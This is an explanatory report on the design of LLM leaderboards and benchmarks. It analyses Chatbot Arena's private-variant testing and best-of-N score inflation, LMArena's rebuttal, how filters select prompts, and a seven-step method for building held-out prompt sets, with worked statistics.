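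Each variant also collects prompts, because a developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the start-up Reka peaked at 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

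Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Some of the repeated prompts were probably greetings, most of which Arena removes before it calculates ratings.

To find out how much Arena data could help a developer, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

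| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Equivalent rating gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to prompts like Arena's. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model could become a much better chatbot without getting better at multiple-choice questions. Training on the Arena examples may have improved the model's answers to open-ended requests in general. A test on chat requests from people who don't use Arena would help settle this, which is a good reason to collect held-out prompts from another source.

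A developer with plenty of Arena data has an advantage on Arena-style tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to produce a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick that could rank near the top of Arena.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model and publishes only the highest rating. The copies' ratings differ only by chance, so the highest will usually be too high. The table assumes that each rating has a standard error of 10 points, or an interval of about plus or minus 20.

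| Identical copies tested | Expected excess in the highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The Bradley–Terry formula can't correct for this, because it treats the published copy's votes as an ordinary sample and doesn't account for the other copies.

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-rated one also brings a real gain. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is again 10. The highest-rated of ten will appear about 22 points better than the average variant. About 11 of those points are real, and the other 11 would disappear if new voters rated the same variant.

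Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of their own model, Aya Vision 8B, on Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points, as between the identical copies, about one time in four, and a gap of at least 38 points, as between the larger models, about one time in 35.

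### Arena's reply and its later rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six of the paper's claims:

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes reduce it towards zero |
| Identical copies can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap |
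| Arena data can improve performance on Arena by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and a judge model, with no human votes |
| Open-source models make up only 8.8% | Open models make up 40.9% if the count includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Large laboratories get preferential treatment | Any developer can test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere itself tested nine |
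| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena published it in March 2024 |

LMArena is right about the 100-point gain. In a simulation, the gain depends on how much the variants' scores vary, and the paper's figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

LMArena's estimate of 11 points is plausible. If a third of votes are ties, luck alone would add about 12 points to the top score among 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each. LMArena calls such boosts "minimal", but 11 points is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

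LMArena replies that luck can easily explain a 17-point gap between identical copies. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that luck, so the reply doesn't answer the objection.

The objection to the 112% figure is fair, since nobody measured how Arena's voters would have rated the Cohere models. Some of the gain would probably carry over to Arena, because Arena-Hard ranks models much as those voters do.

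The disagreement about open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that open-weight and fully open-source models together received 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in its policy that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the published version hadn't made this clear.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. Arena also shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models.

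Other rules have become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) requires developers who release a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This would have covered a case like Llama 4 Maverick, where the public version differed from the one on the leaderboard. But Arena has weakened its commitment to sharing data. An older version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, said that all the votes behind the public leaderboard would be shared from July 2025. Arena now promises only "a fraction of the data".

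Since September 2025, Arena has also marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. LMArena had first planned this label only for developers who tested more than ten variants at once, and would have removed it after 2,000 new votes. That threshold is too low if the earlier votes stay in the calculation. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes, and reducing it to one point would take about 30,000. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the excess immediately, but the rating would be less certain at first.

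### How existing filters choose prompts

The best-known filter gives each prompt one point for each of seven criteria. A prompt scores if it:

- asks for a specific output
- needs knowledge of a particular field
- has several parts or levels
- calls for problem-solving
- calls for creativity
- needs technical accuracy
- relates to the real world

Arena's hard-prompts category requires at least six points. In the examples in *Introducing Hard Prompts* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024), "hello" scores zero, "what is cake" scores one, and a request for a home-made nutrient solution for growing lettuce, with the precise amount of each nutrient, scores six.

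*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used the same criteria to build Arena-Hard. The researchers started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. Software sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then scored every prompt, and the researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged less than five. They picked 250 of the remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

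The filter makes a small set much better at ranking models. Li and colleagues applied it to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared the result with 250 random prompts from the same source. The filtered set's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.915 with Arena's, compared with 0.455 for the random set's. The filtered set also separated 87% of model pairs with confidence, compared with 76% for the random set.

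*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also uses WildChat but keeps more of its variety. The researchers included conversations of up to five turns and took only the last one from each device, so that no single user could dominate. They dropped tasks that three language models all rated easy, then sampled the rest to keep the mix of categories close to WildChat's. In Arena-Hard, by their count, coding and debugging made up more than 57% of tasks. Human reviewers cut the WildBench sample to 1,024 tasks. The researchers also arranged for WildChat's public dataset to leave out these tasks.

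Arena Expert is the strictest of these filters. It selects prompts for depth of reasoning and specificity, and keeps only 5.5% of Arena's prompts, compared with about a third for the hard category. It can separate models that score about the same in other rankings. In December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by five points on LMArena's general ranking but trailed it by 105 on expert prompts.

Filters that reward specificity tend to exclude ambiguous requests. Li and colleagues define a specific prompt as one that asks for a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". An ambiguous prompt loses that point, so it has to meet all six other criteria to get into Arena-Hard. "Book a table for the team on Friday" would not qualify. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes low-scoring topics as "trivial or ambiguous", which seems to treat the two as equally useless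 for testing. In February 2026, Arena also began filtering underspecified prompts out of its ranking of image generators.

Multi-step requests are somewhat better represented. Arena-Hard's criterion about several parts favours those that fit into one message, but the set has none that unfold over several turns. WildBench includes multi-turn requests and has no rule against ambiguity.

Filtering for clear prompts makes sense for someone who wants a stable ranking quickly, since annotators find clear requests easier to judge. But the filtered prompts can't show which model responds best when a user leaves something out.

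### A design in seven steps

No study has tested the whole of the following procedure. Experiments support some of the steps, and the others are a matter of judgment.

1. Sample real requests, with permission, from the people the test should represent, using a source that developers can't see. There is good evidence that the choice of people matters. Scale Labs found that 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about their own field were highly difficult, as were 50.7% of lawyers', and experts in every profession asked harder questions than other people did.

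2. Label every request by type, and record how common each type is before selecting any. A language model can do most of this work. GPT-4-Turbo's labels for the seven criteria agreed with the majority of three other models 85.6% of the time. But models can share the same mistakes, so people should check a sample.

3. Oversample ambiguous and multi-step requests. This is a judgment about what is worth measuring, and it requires a large pool. In Malaviya and colleagues' data, only 1.87% of prompts had several readings, so finding 50 would take about 2,700 requests. About 270 requests would yield 50 that lack essential information.

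4. Attach the missing context to each ambiguous request and a rubric, or list of requirements, to each multi-step one. The evidence is strongest for this step, since both have made verdicts more consistent in experiments. Lin and colleagues gave each WildBench task a checklist of five to ten questions, which two language models drafted and people reviewed. For specialist work, experts can write the criteria, as in *ProfBench*, which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. It is a matter of judgment whether the models should see the context. To test whether a model asks good questions, the evaluator can hide the context from it and have someone play the user, who reveals a fact only when the model asks for it.

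5. Try the prompts on annotators first. Several people should judge the same answers, and some should judge them again later. If people can't work out what a request or its rubric means, it needs rewriting. If they disagree with each other but stick to their own choices, the prompt should stay, because it has probably revealed a difference in taste. How much disagreement to accept is a judgment, but discarding every disputed prompt would remove many of the ambiguous ones.

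6. Add anchors and hidden repeats. There is good evidence that anchors can remove most of the drift that affects all models alike, and repeats show how consistent each annotator is. The saved answers should include ambiguous and multi-step requests, because people's standards for these may change differently.

7. Replace some of the prompts on a schedule. The need for this is clear, but the right rate is a guess. WildBench's second version appeared two months after its first. Replacing a quarter of the set every three months would mean that no prompt stays in use for more than a year, while three quarters of the prompts carry over each time and link the old scores to the new ones. The weights also need updating as usage changes. The share of Arena's prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

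### How many prompts it takes

If annotators give one decisive vote on each prompt and the two models are about equally good, the uncertainty in the win rate is:

margin of error = 98 percentage points / √(number of prompts)

With 500 prompts, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, or about 30 rating points, which is barely small enough to distinguish first place from fifteenth in Arena's text standings of November 2026. Narrowing the margin to 10 rating points takes about 4,600 prompts. Even then, the test would detect a true gap of 10 points only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 9,500 prompts.

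LMSYS published narrower intervals for Arena-Hard, mostly 2 to 3 percentage points either way with 500 prompts. One likely reason is that the judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the calculation treats the two verdicts as separate evidence. The second verdict adds less information than a new prompt would, because it concerns the same answers.

Having more people judge each prompt reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. If five annotators judge every prompt and their votes on it have a correlation of 0.2, the margin falls from 30 rating points to 18. With an unlimited number of annotators it would still be about 14 points, because a different set of 500 prompts might have favoured the other model.

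A small set can still be useful if the models differ a lot on its prompts. A test with fewer than 100 prompts would usually detect a gap as large as the 105 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on expert prompts.

Oversampling makes the results for multi-step requests more precise and the overall result less so. Suppose 60% of a 500-prompt set is multi-step, but only 20% of real use is. To estimate the win rate in real use, the evaluator has to give each multi-step prompt a weight of 20/60, or one third, and each everyday prompt a weight of 80/40, or two. The weighted set is then only as informative as a smaller one:

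effective number of prompts = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 500² / 833 = 300

| | 20% multi-step, as in real use | 60% multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step prompts | 100 | 300 |
| Everyday prompts | 400 | 200 |
| Margin for multi-step requests | 9.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Margin for everyday requests | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
| Margin for real use, after weighting | 4.4 points | 5.7 points |

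This looks like a good trade for a test that is mainly about multi-step requests, because the margin for those requests falls by 4.1 percentage points while the margin for real use rises by only 1.3.

The evaluator should publish both the skewed score, which counts every prompt in the set equally, and the reweighted one. In the earlier example, model X would get 45% of the votes against model Y under the skewed score and 55% under the reweighted score, so either number alone would mislead some readers. Separate scores for each type of request would also let readers apply their own weights. The evaluator should fix the official weights before seeing any results, because otherwise it could easily choose weights that favour a particular model.

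### What secrecy costs

Keeping prompts secret prevents outsiders from checking them. Because Arena-Hard's prompts were public, Lin and colleagues could point out that they were mostly about coding. If the prompts had been secret, users might have mistaken the ranking for a measure of general helpfulness. A secret set can also contain mistaken rubrics or requests that favour one developer's model, which only the evaluator could notice.

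The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing prompts as they leave the set. Before testing begins, the evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short code that reveals nothing useful about the prompts but would change if anyone altered them. Outsiders could later use it to confirm that the published prompts were the ones in the test. Until the prompts are published, an independent auditor could read the set and report on its contents.

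Testing can also expose the held-out prompts. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers, but they have to send prompts to a closed model through its developer's interface, so a single full test puts all 500 prompts on that company's servers. If the judge model belongs to another company, that company also receives the prompts, along with the answers and rubrics. A contract can forbid both companies to keep or train on this material, but the evaluator would have difficulty detecting a breach.

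Regularly replacing some of the prompts makes it possible to check for leaks. If a developer has trained on the old prompts, its model should do better against other models on those prompts than on the new ones. However, with 375 old prompts and 125 new ones, the margin of error for the difference in one model's win rate between the two sets is about 10 percentage points, so only a large advantage would be detectable.

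A developer can also get an inflated score on a secret set without reading it, by submitting many variants and keeping the one that scores best. With 500 prompts, luck could raise the rating of the best of 27 identical variants by about 31 points if their errors were independent. The excess would probably be smaller, because all the variants answer the same prompts. The evaluator can prevent this by giving each developer one score per release, or by publishing the score of every variant it tests.
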